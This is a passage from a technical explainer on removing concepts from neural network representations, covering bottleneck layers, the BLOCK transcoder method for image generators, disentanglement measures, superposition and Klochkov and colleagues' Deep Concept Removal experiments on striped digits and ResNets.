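The intrinsic dimension cannot simply replace m in the formula 1/m, because a curve has an intrinsic dimension of one but can bend through hundreds of dimensions, and deleting one of them may barely change it. The substitution is safer when the representations lie in a flat space, as they do under neural collapse. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) describes neural collapse as a state in which the last-layer representations of each class shrink towards their class average. Ten class averages span at most nine dimensions around their common centre. If the concept direction lies in that space and is otherwise random, deleting it removes a ninth, or 11 per cent, of the squared length of a typical direction there.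 That is over 300 times the estimate from M7's width. Klochkov and colleagues report no effective dimensions for M7, so it is unknown whether its last layer had collapsed.

A layer can also be narrow in the sense that it uses few of its dimensions. This can happen near the output of a language model whose layers all have the same width, so a table of layer widths may not show the contraction that matters.

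A layer can mix concepts nonlinearly without contracting. Suppose one layer stores two separate numbers: s, which is 1 if an image has stripes and 0 otherwise, and d, which is 1 if the digit contains a closed loop and 0 otherwise. Removing s leaves d intact. Now suppose the only number in the next layer that depends on d is s + d − 1, with negative values replaced by zero. It equals 1 when the image has both stripes and a loop, and 0 otherwise. Its average is higher for striped images than for unstriped ones, so equalising the averages within that number means making it constant, which destroys its information about loops.

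Each nonlinear step can add to this mixing. In M7, the last layer is the narrowest and also follows the most nonlinear steps. Depth, as well as width, could therefore explain a finding that removal works better in earlier layers.

### Removing a concept at a bottleneck

Intervening at a narrow layer can also have advantages. Information missing from a bottleneck's output is missing from everything computed after it. This is true of any layer in a simple chain such as M7, wide or narrow, but it is more useful in networks with several routes, where removing a concept from one route leaves it on the others. Every route passes through the bottleneck, so removing the concept there removes it from all of them. A small layer also takes little compute to modify.

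The guarantee covers only information that has been completely removed. Linear erasure may leave traces that the nonlinear layers after a bottleneck can still use.

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) based their method, BLOCK, on this idea in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. They use it on the text-to-image models Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and two sizes of Infinity. In these models, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and BLOCK replaces the small layer that passes those numbers to the much larger network that generates the image.

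The replacement is a transcoder, a network that learns to give the same output as the original layer by way of a much larger set of features. It works in two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here x is the layer's input, and z has 16 times as many entries as x. TopK keeps the 32 largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. The output ŷ is a weighted sum of 32 columns of W_dec, one for each active feature. Earlier transcoders kept z sparse by penalizing the total size of its entries, but Kumar and colleagues found that this shrank values without cleanly separating active from inactive features, and left many features permanently unused. They trained the transcoder on 17,600 prompts without running the image network. Training took about 10 to 100 minutes, depending on the model.

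To remove "Van Gogh", the method runs the tokens of that name through the transcoder and records which features become active. It pairs each of these features with one that is active for an empty token, then replaces the original feature's column in W_dec with a rescaled copy of its partner's column. Whenever the name appears in a prompt, the active features now add up to the output for an empty token.

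The table shows how often a vision-language model recognised the requested object or style in the images. The third column gives its accuracy on images from the unmodified generator.

| Generator | Concept type | Recognised before removal | Target recognised after removal | Other concepts of that type recognised after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Object | 94.3% | 32.0% | 93.0% |
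| Flux | Object | 95.3% | 6.8% | 96.6% |
| Infinity-2B | Object | 95.6% | 8.8% | 84.5% |
| Infinity-8B | Object | 96.4% | 9.8% | 95.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Style | 62.1% | 30.4% | 67.3% |
| Flux | Style | 31.8% | 11.4% | 36.1% |
| Infinity-2B | Style | 38.8% | 13.2% | 39.6% |
| Infinity-8B | Style | 63.2% | 14.6% | 63.7% |

Damage to other concepts is small in seven of the eight rows, but in Infinity-2B recognition of other objects fell by 11 points. Removal was weakest for objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where almost a third of the images still showed the target. UCE, a competing method that edits the generator's weights with a formula, removed objects more thoroughly there, leaving the target recognisable in only 16 per cent of images. But it reduced recognition of other objects to 82 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for BLOCK.

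The style results should be compared with Flux's performance before any removal. Flux produces a recognisable style less than a third of the time, so an unmodified copy would already score 68 per cent on style removal. BLOCK scored 89 per cent. UCE and another competitor, LOCOEDIT, scored 67 and 66 per cent, no better than the unmodified model.

Removal was incomplete, even though every prompt passes through the modified layer. Kumar and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Ring-A-Bell, which searches for prompts that bring back a suppressed concept. Its success rate fell sharply, from 58 to 25 per cent. BLOCK redirects the features that respond to a concept's name, but other wordings may convey the same concept through other features.

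Removing a feature from a narrow layer can damage the features that overlap with it. Splitting the layer into features, as a transcoder does, avoids this damage as long as few features are active at once. In the triangle, suppose only feature 2 is present, so that h = w₂. Projecting out w₁ still shortens w₂, because projection deletes a direction from every input whether or not the concept is there. A decoder that first detects which features are present would find no feature 1 and change nothing. But if features 1 and 2 are both present in amount 1, the simple decoder described earlier recovers only half of each, and with all three present it recovers nothing. BLOCK has a further advantage over that decoder, because its transcoder reads the layer's input and need not recover features that the layer itself has merged.

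The features also have to be specific to the concept, because BLOCK redirects all 32 that are active on each of the concept's tokens, including any that other concepts use. The transcoder separates concepts best when its training prompts included them. In one test, Kumar and colleagues trained it on five of ten styles, then removed each of the ten in turn from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The removed style remained recognisable in 29 per cent of images if it had been included in the training, and in 47 per cent if it had not. Recognition of the styles that were meant to survive was 70 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second.

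These results show that removing a concept at a bottleneck can do little harm to the rest of the system. They are weaker evidence about whether the bottleneck is the best place to remove it, because UCE and LOCOEDIT differ from BLOCK in technique as well as location. The closest comparison is with SAeUron, which also splits representations into sparse features but does so in the middle of the image network. BLOCK did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but SAeUron was built for an older type of generator.

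## Do wider networks keep concepts apart?

A layer can have ample room to separate concepts, and yet removing one there can greatly reduce performance on the task, as in M7's last layer. We therefore need experiments to find out whether wider networks keep concepts apart in practice. Researchers call this separation "disentanglement", but they use the word for three different properties.

### Three meanings of disentanglement

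In the most literal sense, a network keeps concepts apart if each concept has its own unit, which responds to that concept and nothing else. A unit is a single number in the representation or, in a convolutional layer, a channel. In a looser sense, concepts are apart if their directions don't overlap, although each direction may run across many units. Keeping concepts apart can also mean statistical independence, where knowing one concept gives no information about another.

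A small example shows how these can come apart. Suppose a layer has two units, one storing stripes, s, and the other storing loops, d. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives

((s − d)/√2, (s + d)/√2).

Both units now respond to both concepts, but the stripe direction (1, 1)/√2 and the loop direction (−1, 1)/√2 are still perpendicular. Projecting out the stripe direction therefore leaves the loops at full strength. Whether striped images tend to contain loops depends only on the images.

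To remove a concept, its direction needs to be separate only from the directions that later layers use for the task. Having one unit per concept would be sufficient but not necessary. A layer's axes are perpendicular, so the directions would not overlap, and removal would mean setting one number to zero. Statistical independence affects the part of the cost to the task that no choice of layer can avoid.

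### Counting concept detectors

The claim that wider layers separate concepts better goes back to *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which measured how well single units match concepts. Klochkov and colleagues cite it in support of penalising a concept before the network narrows.

The measurement uses images labelled for 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, Bau and colleagues find the level that its output exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all image positions. They mark the regions above that level and compare them with the regions labelled with a concept, such as "dog". The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area that either one covers, with both areas added up over all the images. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it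 when about 8 per cent of each overlaps the other, but the ranking of networks stayed the same at other thresholds. A layer's result is the number of different concepts that its channels detect, called its number of unique detectors.

AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 256 channels in its last convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues tripled this to 768 and trained the network to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Its accuracy was about 0.5 percentage points lower than the standard AlexNet's, but the layer had detectors for many more distinct concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of concepts detected. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it to recognise scenes.

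They call the experiment preliminary, and they changed more than width. They also removed the large layers that normally follow the convolutions, and averaged each channel over the whole image before the final classification. These changes might themselves make channels specialise. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tripled the width of the earlier convolutional layers, except the first. The widened layers again had more unique detectors, and this time accuracy was about 0.5 points above the standard network's. The result therefore extends beyond the last layer, but the wider network still differed from AlexNet in those other ways.

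A wider layer is also more likely to contain a channel that matches a given concept, even if its channels are no more specialised. When Zhou and colleagues compared families of image classifiers, ResNet had the most unique detectors, but VGG had the most per channel.

The bigger problem for concept removal is that the count depends on units, not directions. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced its 256 channels with 256 perpendicular mixtures of them. This eliminated 80 per cent of the unique detectors but lost no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation. When Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's later layers, accuracy was nearly the same with a rotated representation (51.7 per cent) as with the original (51.9 per cent).

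The rotation does not change the cost of removal either. If Q is the rotation, the task direction u and concept direction v become Qu and Qv, and

(Qu)·(Qv) = u·v,

so the angle between them is the same as before. Projecting out Qv after the rotation gives the same result as projecting out v first and then rotating. Two layers can therefore be equally good places to remove a concept even though one has five times as many unique detectors as the other.

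Differences between trained networks may have the same explanation. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each layer's outputs, sharply reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the representation.

### Larger models and single units

Later work found that single units are not generally easier to interpret in larger models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine image classifiers, ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). One reason to expect an improvement was that a larger model could give each feature its own unit instead of relying on superposition.

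Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. When the examples were natural photographs, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the two new images were less extreme. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The nine models tested included ResNet-50 and a wider version, WideResNet-50, and the study found no practically relevant difference between any of the models.

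*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a larger study by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the human participants with a model of image similarity, which made it possible to score more than 70 million units from 835 classifiers. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. A layer's position and width also influenced its score, so comparisons between whole models may miss effects of width within them. But like *Network Dissection*, this study and the smaller one looked at single units, so they cannot show how far apart the directions for different concepts are.

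### Do directions separate?

The main evidence that width separates directions is still the 1/m pattern from the previous section. None of the studies discussed here widened a network, retrained it and measured the angle between a concept's direction and the directions its task uses.

Some research finds that wider sparse autoencoders separate concepts better, but this is evidence about the width of the autoencoder rather than the network it is trained on. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how differently a unit responds to different concepts. Their score is 0 if the unit's outputs have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. On texts from 14 categories, the units of the language model Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.405. An autoencoder with about 16,000 features averaged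 0.621, and one with about 65,000 averaged 0.680.

The autoencoders also made removal more selective when it was gradual. Fereidouni and colleagues reduced each feature's output according to how likely its value was to have come from the target concept. This worked better on autoencoder features than on the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched features off completely, the autoencoder features did better in only 19 of 40.

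The language model and its layers were the same size throughout, so these results are about describing a given representation better. The score may also favour large dictionaries, because a feature gets the top score if it is active for only one concept, and a large dictionary has room for many such features.

Separate features within a layer may not be enough for a clean edit. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and studied how two language models represented them. A linear probe for one property could detect it while performing at chance on the others. Most sparse-autoencoder features were sensitive to only one property, but each property was spread over several features. A probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

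Mueller and colleagues then changed the feature most closely associated with each property and measured the effect on the model. Changing one feature often affected several properties, even though the effects of different features hardly interacted. Later layers can use one direction for many purposes, so measuring an angle at one layer cannot replace checking how the removal affects the output. The experiment altered single features instead of removing whole concepts, but the same caution applies to removal.

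### Wider networks and spurious correlations

A network can keep two concepts apart and still use both for its task. When one of them is a spurious cue, widening the network can make it rely more on that cue. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. They weighted the training examples so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally, and increased the network's width from 1 to 96.

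Average accuracy improved with width, but worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4 per cent in the narrowest network to below 40 per cent in networks wide enough to fit the training data perfectly. Blonde men, the smallest group in the data, were the hardest to classify. A narrow network cannot memorise them, so it has to learn about hair to classify them correctly. A wide network can use gender for most people and memorise the exceptions, which doesn't help with blonde men outside the training data. Without the weighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every width.

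Sagawa and colleagues investigated the cause with artificial data and a simple model of variable width. When the groups were the same size, or when noise replaced the spurious features, the wide models had the best worst-group accuracy. This suggests that wide networks rely more on a spurious concept if it is available but perform best once it is gone, so removing a concept and widening a network can work well together. In this experiment, though, the concept was missing from the inputs from the start. Removing it from a layer of a trained wide network could reduce its accuracy on the task, because the network relies on the concept.

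The study shows that a wider network is no substitute for balanced data. For the large models, discarding majority-group examples improved worst-group accuracy much more than weighting did. The study did not measure directions, so it is not evidence that width entangles concepts.

### Training that reduces superposition

If crowding is the problem, adversarial training might reduce it without changing the width. This method includes adversarial examples in the training data. These are inputs with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks became more vulnerable to such inputs as they stored more features per dimension. The researchers briefly tried adversarial training to reduce superposition, but decided to try other approaches first because of its cost and complexity.

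In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Half the training loss came from inputs altered to cause errors, with each change limited to 10 per cent of the original input's length. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than networks with ordinary training. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was half as large.

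Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. They reasoned that more superposition makes a representation harder to reconstruct from a few features. The error was lower for versions of ResNet18 trained against stronger attacks. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but the robust versions may also represent less.

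In toy networks, adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network discard features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy networks on 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. In all four settings tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while ordinary training dropped none in two of the settings. The experiment made it likely that adversarial training would drop the weak features, because the attacks were more than four times as large as a weak feature's maximum value. Still, the result shows that discarding features can be enough to reduce superposition, because it leaves more width for each remaining feature.

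This could help with removal if the unwanted concept is a weak cue, since training may then drop it automatically. But training could just as easily drop weak cues that the task needs. The arrangement of the remaining features may also be a problem. In Elimadi's networks, the surviving features tended to form pairs pointing in opposite directions along the same axis, which limits interference between them during normal use. This is the worst arrangement for projection, because deleting one feature of a pair also deletes the other. Lower average superposition therefore does not guarantee that a given concept is easier to remove.

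### Giving a concept its own place

Another approach is to decide before training where a concept will go. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested this on small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and reconstruct it. The concept to remove was red.

Each representation ẑ is scaled to length one. The training loss adds two terms to the reconstruction error. One pushes representations apart if they are very similar, and applies to every example. The other applies only to examples labelled as red, and equals

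1 − ẑ·v,

where v is a direction fixed in advance, here the first axis. This term is zero when ẑ points exactly along v, so it pulls red towards that axis while leaving the network free to arrange the other colours. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough.

After training, Fraser and Wielopolski removed red either by projecting out v while the network was running or by permanently setting to zero all the weights into and out of the first number. The table shows how much each method increased the reconstruction error. The "isolated" network was also trained with a penalty that pushed all examples away from the first axis, strongly at first and more weakly later, so that red could move into an empty space.

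| Colour | Anchored, projection | Anchored, weights zeroed | Isolated, projection | Isolated, weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected error is 0.25 if the network shows mid-grey instead of red, and 0.33 if it shows a random colour. Both methods therefore removed red almost completely. But zeroing the weights in the anchored network also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, because nothing had stopped the network from storing cyan at the other end of the same axis. A full projection should have damaged cyan too, so the version tested presumably removed only positive amounts of red. The extra penalty solved the problem by keeping other colours off the axis.

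Fraser and Wielopolski chose the networks behind these figures for their selectivity, from 60 training runs of each design. On average, similarity to red explained 95 per cent of the variation in error after projection in the anchored networks, but 86 per cent after zeroing weights in the isolated ones, where results also varied much more between runs.

The method addresses the geometric cost by reserving a direction for the concept instead of relying on training to leave one free. This requires some width, and these networks had plenty. A colour has three degrees of freedom, and so does a vector of four numbers with a fixed length, so even the smaller network did not need superposition. The isolated network had one more number to spare. A crowded layer would be a harder test. So would a concept correlated with the task, because a network could still rely on the concept wherever it is stored.

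Fraser and Wielopolski had not yet tried the method on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Their later post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, lists open questions about doing so, including which layers to treat and whether information about a concept could bypass its reserved place. It is also unclear how many concepts a network can accommodate this way before its performance on the task suffers. The method works during training, so it cannot help remove a concept chosen after training.

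### What the evidence supports

There is evidence that widening AlexNet produces more individual units that detect concepts, up to a limit. But comparisons across many newer models do not show that scale makes units more interpretable. Neither finding is a reason to choose a particular layer for removing a concept, because the number of detectors can change drastically without changing how much the removal harms the task.

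In both theory and measurements, directions overlap less on average as layers get wider. This plausibly makes it safer to remove a concept unrelated to the task, especially with methods that delete many directions. There is no comparable evidence for a concept that training has tied to the task. Reserving a direction in advance has so far worked only in toy networks.

Widening a network cannot make correlated concepts statistically independent, because the correlation is in the data, but the correlation affects some methods less than others. As Mueller and colleagues increased the correlation between sentiment and subject area in the training sentences, linear probes remained about equally accurate up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between pairs of sentences was unaffected even when the correlation was complete. Choosing better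 examples is therefore a more promising way to get a cleaner concept direction than widening the network.

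## Penalising a concept before the network contracts

Deep Concept Removal, a training method by Klochkov and colleagues, penalises a concept at several layers at once. The rule for choosing these layers is based on width, and it is to take most of the layers that come just before a contraction. The rule comes from experiments on small digit-reading networks, in which several other things changed along with width.

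### A penalty on the probe's weights

The concept dataset contains equal numbers of examples with and without the concept. While the network trains on its task, the method also runs these examples through it and fits a linear probe at each chosen layer. The probe's weights v minimise

average classification loss + (λ/2)‖v‖²,

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The constant λ, usually 0.1, discourages large weights. A layer may output far more numbers than the concept dataset has examples, so without λ many different probes could fit equally well. With it there is exactly one best probe. The penalty on the network is ‖v‖², added up over the chosen layers.

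The penalty is zero only if the two groups of examples have the same average representation. At v = 0 the probe gives every example a probability of one half, and the slope of its loss is a quarter of the difference between the group averages. If the averages are equal, the slope is zero and no other weights fit better. The LEACE formula also enforces equal averages, so a penalty of zero means linear erasure on the concept dataset.

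To reduce the penalty, the training algorithm must know how v will respond to a change in the network's weights W. At the best fit, the slope of the probe's loss is zero. A small change in W alters the representations and moves the slope away from zero, so v has to shift until the slope is zero again. The size of that shift is

dv/dW = −D⁻¹ × (change in slope per change in W),

where the matrix D describes how quickly the slope changes with v. Calculating the shift in this way, without refitting the probe, is called implicit differentiation. If the probe gives example i, with representation hᵢ, a probability pᵢ, then D is λ times the identity matrix plus the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)hᵢhᵢᵀ.

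Some layers of the image classifier ResNet-50 output about 800,000 numbers, so D would have 640 billion entries. Klochkov and colleagues avoid building it by approximating D from a few batches of examples and then using the Woodbury formula, an algebraic identity, to get a system with one equation per example. Small batches can make training unstable. Using more batches helps but takes longer, while a larger λ may stop the probe from fitting the concept well.

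The method updates the probe before every change to the network. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) explain that if the direction stays fixed while the earlier layers continue to train, those layers may move the concept to a different direction, where the removal no longer affects it.

### Why the layers need batch normalisation

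A network could lower the penalty just by changing the scale of its representation, without making the concept any harder to recognise. Suppose a layer outputs one number, +1 for striped images and −1 for others. With λ = 0.1, the best probe weight is 1.63 and the penalty is 2.67. If the network multiplies the number by ten, a weight of 0.52 is enough and the penalty falls to 0.28. If it divides the number by ten, λ keeps the weight too small to compensate, and the penalty falls to 0.24.

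Klochkov and colleagues therefore apply batch normalisation at the end of each penalised layer. It shifts and rescales each channel to mean zero and standard deviation one, which would return all three versions of the example to ±1. Batch normalisation usually then multiplies each channel by a learned scale, so that scale must stay fixed to close the loophole completely.

Batch normalisation does not stop a network from copying the concept into many numbers in a layer. If 100 numbers all equal +1 for striped images and −1 for others, the best probe spreads its weights over them and the penalty is 0.28, the same as for a single number ten times as large. A low penalty therefore does not prove that the concept has been removed, and equal penalties at a narrow and a wide layer may mean different things. The accuracy of a separate probe is a better check.

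### How this differs from an ordinary adversary

In ordinary adversarial training, the encoder is trained to increase the adversary's loss. At the adversary's best fit, a small shift in its weights v has no effect on that loss, so the encoder can treat v as constant. Klochkov and colleagues show that implicit differentiation would therefore change nothing. Their own penalty, which shrinks ‖v‖², does need implicit differentiation, because ‖v‖² depends on the network only through the fit and treating v as constant would give the encoder no signal.

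The examples also differ, because an ordinary adversary learns the concept from the task's training data, where concept and label may be correlated. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) varied the strength of that correlation. After adversarial training, a probe's accuracy stayed above 50 per cent, by an amount that depended on the correlation. As with profession and gender in the biographies, features that the task needs still predict the concept. A balanced concept dataset avoids this conflict.

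Klochkov and colleagues also tried their penalty on examples that kept the correlations of the original population. They wanted a representation of faces from which other people could build fair classifiers, with gender as the sensitive concept. They penalised only the last layer and found this sufficient. The new classifiers used only that layer's output, so gender information in earlier layers could not reach them by another route. For the label "attractive", they compared how often men and women with the same true label were classified as attractive. The larger gap across the two true labels was 7.3 percentage points, compared with 14.8 for a competing method, though accuracy was lower (70.9 against 74.6 per cent). For "big nose", the competing method did slightly better on both measures.

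### The striped digits

The main experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Klochkov and colleagues put stripes behind every training digit and rotated them by 36 degrees times the digit. The test digits had plain backgrounds, so a network that relied on stripes would fail on them. Stripes rotated by 180 degrees look much the same, so the angle alone only narrows the answer to two digits, such as 0 and 5. The network may therefore still need some information about shape to fit the training data.

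The concept dataset contained digits with and without stripes. This meant that the network saw plain digits during training, although without their labels.

The researchers compared three networks by An and colleagues, M3, M5 and M7, named for their filter sizes. M7 is the example from earlier. M5 uses 5 by 5 filters, so each layer removes four rows and four columns from the grid. Its grids measure 24, 20, 16, 12 and 8 on each side, with 32, 64, 96, 128 and 160 channels, which gives widths of 18,432, 25,600, 24,576, 18,432 and 10,240.

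Klochkov and colleagues first penalised stripes only at the last convolutional layer, just before the final classifier. The last column shows accuracy on plain test digits.

| Network | Filters | Convolutional layers | Last two widths | Final contraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 3 × 3 | 10 | 16,000 → 11,264 | 1.4 times | 98% |
| M5 | 5 × 5 | 5 | 18,432 → 10,240 | 1.8 times | about 97% |
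| M7 | 7 × 7 | 4 | 14,400 → 3,072 | 4.7 times | 84% |

When An and colleagues trained the three networks on ordinary digits, all of them averaged about 99.7 per cent accuracy, so M7 is not generally worse at reading digits.

Adding an earlier layer to the penalty fixed M7. The best pair was layer 2 (the widest) and layer 4 (the last), which raised accuracy to about 98 per cent. Penalising layer 3 alone could also work well, with little decline during longer training. Klochkov and colleagues speculate that layer 2 pairs better with layer 4 than layer 3 does because layer 3 is already somewhat contracted.

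M7's accuracy reached 96 per cent early in training, though inconsistently, before it declined. Its narrow last layer could therefore hold enough information to read most plain digits while under the penalty. The later decline may come from entanglement or from instability, which is common when one part of a network trains against another. Someone with labelled plain digits could have stopped training early and avoided most of the loss, but such examples may not be available in practice.

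In all the digit experiments, the training loss included a third term, which measured how accurately a small decoder could reconstruct the image from the representation. This term made the first 20 or so epochs (passes through the training data) more stable, but was unnecessary by about the hundredth. It encourages the last layer to keep information about the whole image, so it may also have limited the damage from the penalty.

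A harder test used a concept dataset of handwritten letters, some with stripes at random angles and some without, so M7, penalised at layers 2 and 4, was trained without any plain digits. Its accuracy was only about 3 per cent lower than with the digit-based concept dataset. The penalty had removed something about stripes that was general enough to carry over from letters to digits.

### Testing the rule on a residual network

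Klochkov and colleagues' rule, drawn from M7, is to penalise most layers whose total width is significantly larger than the next layer's. They tested it on a small residual network (ResNet) with 14 layers and 178,000 parameters. Each block in a ResNet has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The blocks in this one repeatedly narrow and widen the representation.

The main text lists layers 4, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 13 as coming before a contraction. It includes layer 13 because the ten class scores follow it. The appendix omits layer 11 without explanation.

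Klochkov and colleagues report results for 15 sets of layers, but the "train" and "test" headings in their table appear to be swapped. As printed, several networks score 100 per cent on test digits and less than 50 per cent on their own training images. A network that relies on stripes should do the opposite, and they write that it is test performance that varies widely. The table below corrects the headings and includes only sets of four layers, to keep the number of penalised layers constant. Each figure is an average over three runs.

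| Penalised layers | Number before a contraction | Striped training digits | Plain test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10, 13 | 4 | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| 2, 8, 10, 11 | 3 | 98.9% | 79.8% |
| 5, 6, 7, 13 | 2 | 97.4% | 74.5% |
| 1, 2, 9, 12 | 0 | 100.0% | 47.0% |
| 5, 6, 9, 12 | 0 | 100.0% | 35.5% |

Accuracy on plain digits rises with the number of layers that precede a contraction. If layer 11 does not count, the second set has two such layers instead of three, but the overall pattern remains. In the first set, removal also reduced accuracy on the striped training digits from 100 to 91 per cent.

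Klochkov and colleagues conclude that penalising at least four layers from their list ensures successful removal. The best result, 95.6 per cent, came from layers 1, 7, 8, 11 and 13. Four of those layers are on the list according to the main text, but only three according to the appendix.

Penalising the last layer, layer 13, may matter more than the number of contractions. All five sets of layers that scored above 80 per cent included layers 7 and 13. The six sets with layer 13 scored between 74.5 and 95.6 per cent, while the nine without it scored between 19.7 and 79.8. The results therefore support penalising the last layer along with earlier ones at least as clearly as they support counting contractions.

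Shortcuts could also produce the pattern in the table, even if contraction caused no entanglement. The network resembles ResNet-50, where each block has three layers and a shortcut that rejoins the main route at the wide third layer. Fourteen layers would fit an opening layer, four such blocks and a final classifier, so the blocks would end at layers 4, 7, 10 and 13. A penalty where the two routes meet can cover everything the block passes on, but if the penalty is on a narrow layer inside the block, the shortcut can still carry the concept past it.

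### Faces, birds and coloured digits

Klochkov and colleagues also tested the method on four datasets with spurious correlations:

- CelebA is the blond-hair task that Sagawa and colleagues used, with gender as the concept to remove. The concept dataset contained only people with brown hair, to separate gender from hair colour.
- Waterbirds shows birds against land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the concept is the background. The researchers used the validation images as the concept dataset to reduce the correlation between bird and background.
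- The coloured digits are red or green. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that reads every digit correctly scores about 75 per cent. Colour agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time.
- In this version of the striped digits, 95 per cent of the training images have stripes.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network, then trains again with more weight on the examples that network misclassified. Group DRO directly minimises the worst group's loss, which requires a group label for every training example.

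| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Striped digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 0.2% | 93.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 86.0% | 71.5% | 91.1% |
| Deep Concept Removal | 83.9% | 68.2% | 57.4% | 96.5% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 72.7% | 96.0% |

Deep Concept Removal did well on faces and striped digits. On coloured digits it greatly improved on ordinary training, but its results had a standard deviation of 16.8 points between runs. On Waterbirds it was 17 points worse than ordinary training. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that it removes higher-level features more effectively than lower-level ones, which are deeply ingrained in the representation. They count stripes as higher-level than colour.

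That explanation doesn't fully account for Waterbirds. If the background had only been hard to remove, accuracy should have stayed near the 85.5 per cent of ordinary training. The much lower result suggests that the penalty damaged information about the birds, or that the training set-up was less suitable. The second possibility is hard to exclude because the Waterbirds figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, each with its own tuning.

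These benchmarks are also a weak test of the rule. The researchers penalised only the 22nd, 40th and 49th convolutional layers of a ResNet-50. If layers are counted along the main route, these are the ends of the last three of the network's four stages, with widths of about 401,000, 201,000 and 100,000 for the images used. The researchers left out the widest layers, at about 803,000. All 16 of the network's blocks end in a wide layer that precedes a contraction, so the penalty covered only a few of the layers the rule recommends.

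Another experiment on CelebA removed all blond men from the training data and compared ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18. The first column of results shows the lowest accuracy among the three groups that remained in training.

| Method | Network | Worst group seen in training | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 76.8% |
| Ordinary training | ResNet-18 | 74.7% | 73.3% |
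| Deep Concept Removal | ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 80.3% |
| Deep Concept Removal | ResNet-18 | 85.0% | 81.1% |

Klochkov and colleagues attribute ResNet-18's better results to its having fewer contracting layers. Its width falls only at the start, between stages and at the end. They penalised layers 5, 9 and 17, which are three of the about five layers that precede a contraction, a much larger share than in ResNet-50. This fits the rule, but the networks also differ in size and depth. For blond men, the two networks' results differ by less than a point, with standard deviations of 4.0 and 8.5 points, so ResNet-18's advantage is clear only for groups seen in training.

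Another experiment trained ResNet-18 to tell photographs of professors from those of primary school teachers, with penalties on gender at the same three layers. At the last layer, the accuracy of a probe for gender fell to chance, while probes for youth and for eyeglasses lost only a little accuracy. This is the study's best evidence that the method can leave other concepts largely intact in realistic images, but it covers only two such concepts and one small network.

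### Where earlier researchers attached adversaries

Klochkov and colleagues contrast their method with the usual practice of attaching an adversary only to the layer before the output. Some earlier researchers deliberately chose a narrow layer. Much of their work concerns domain adaptation, in which a network trained on labelled examples from one source must work on examples from another, and the concept to remove is the source.

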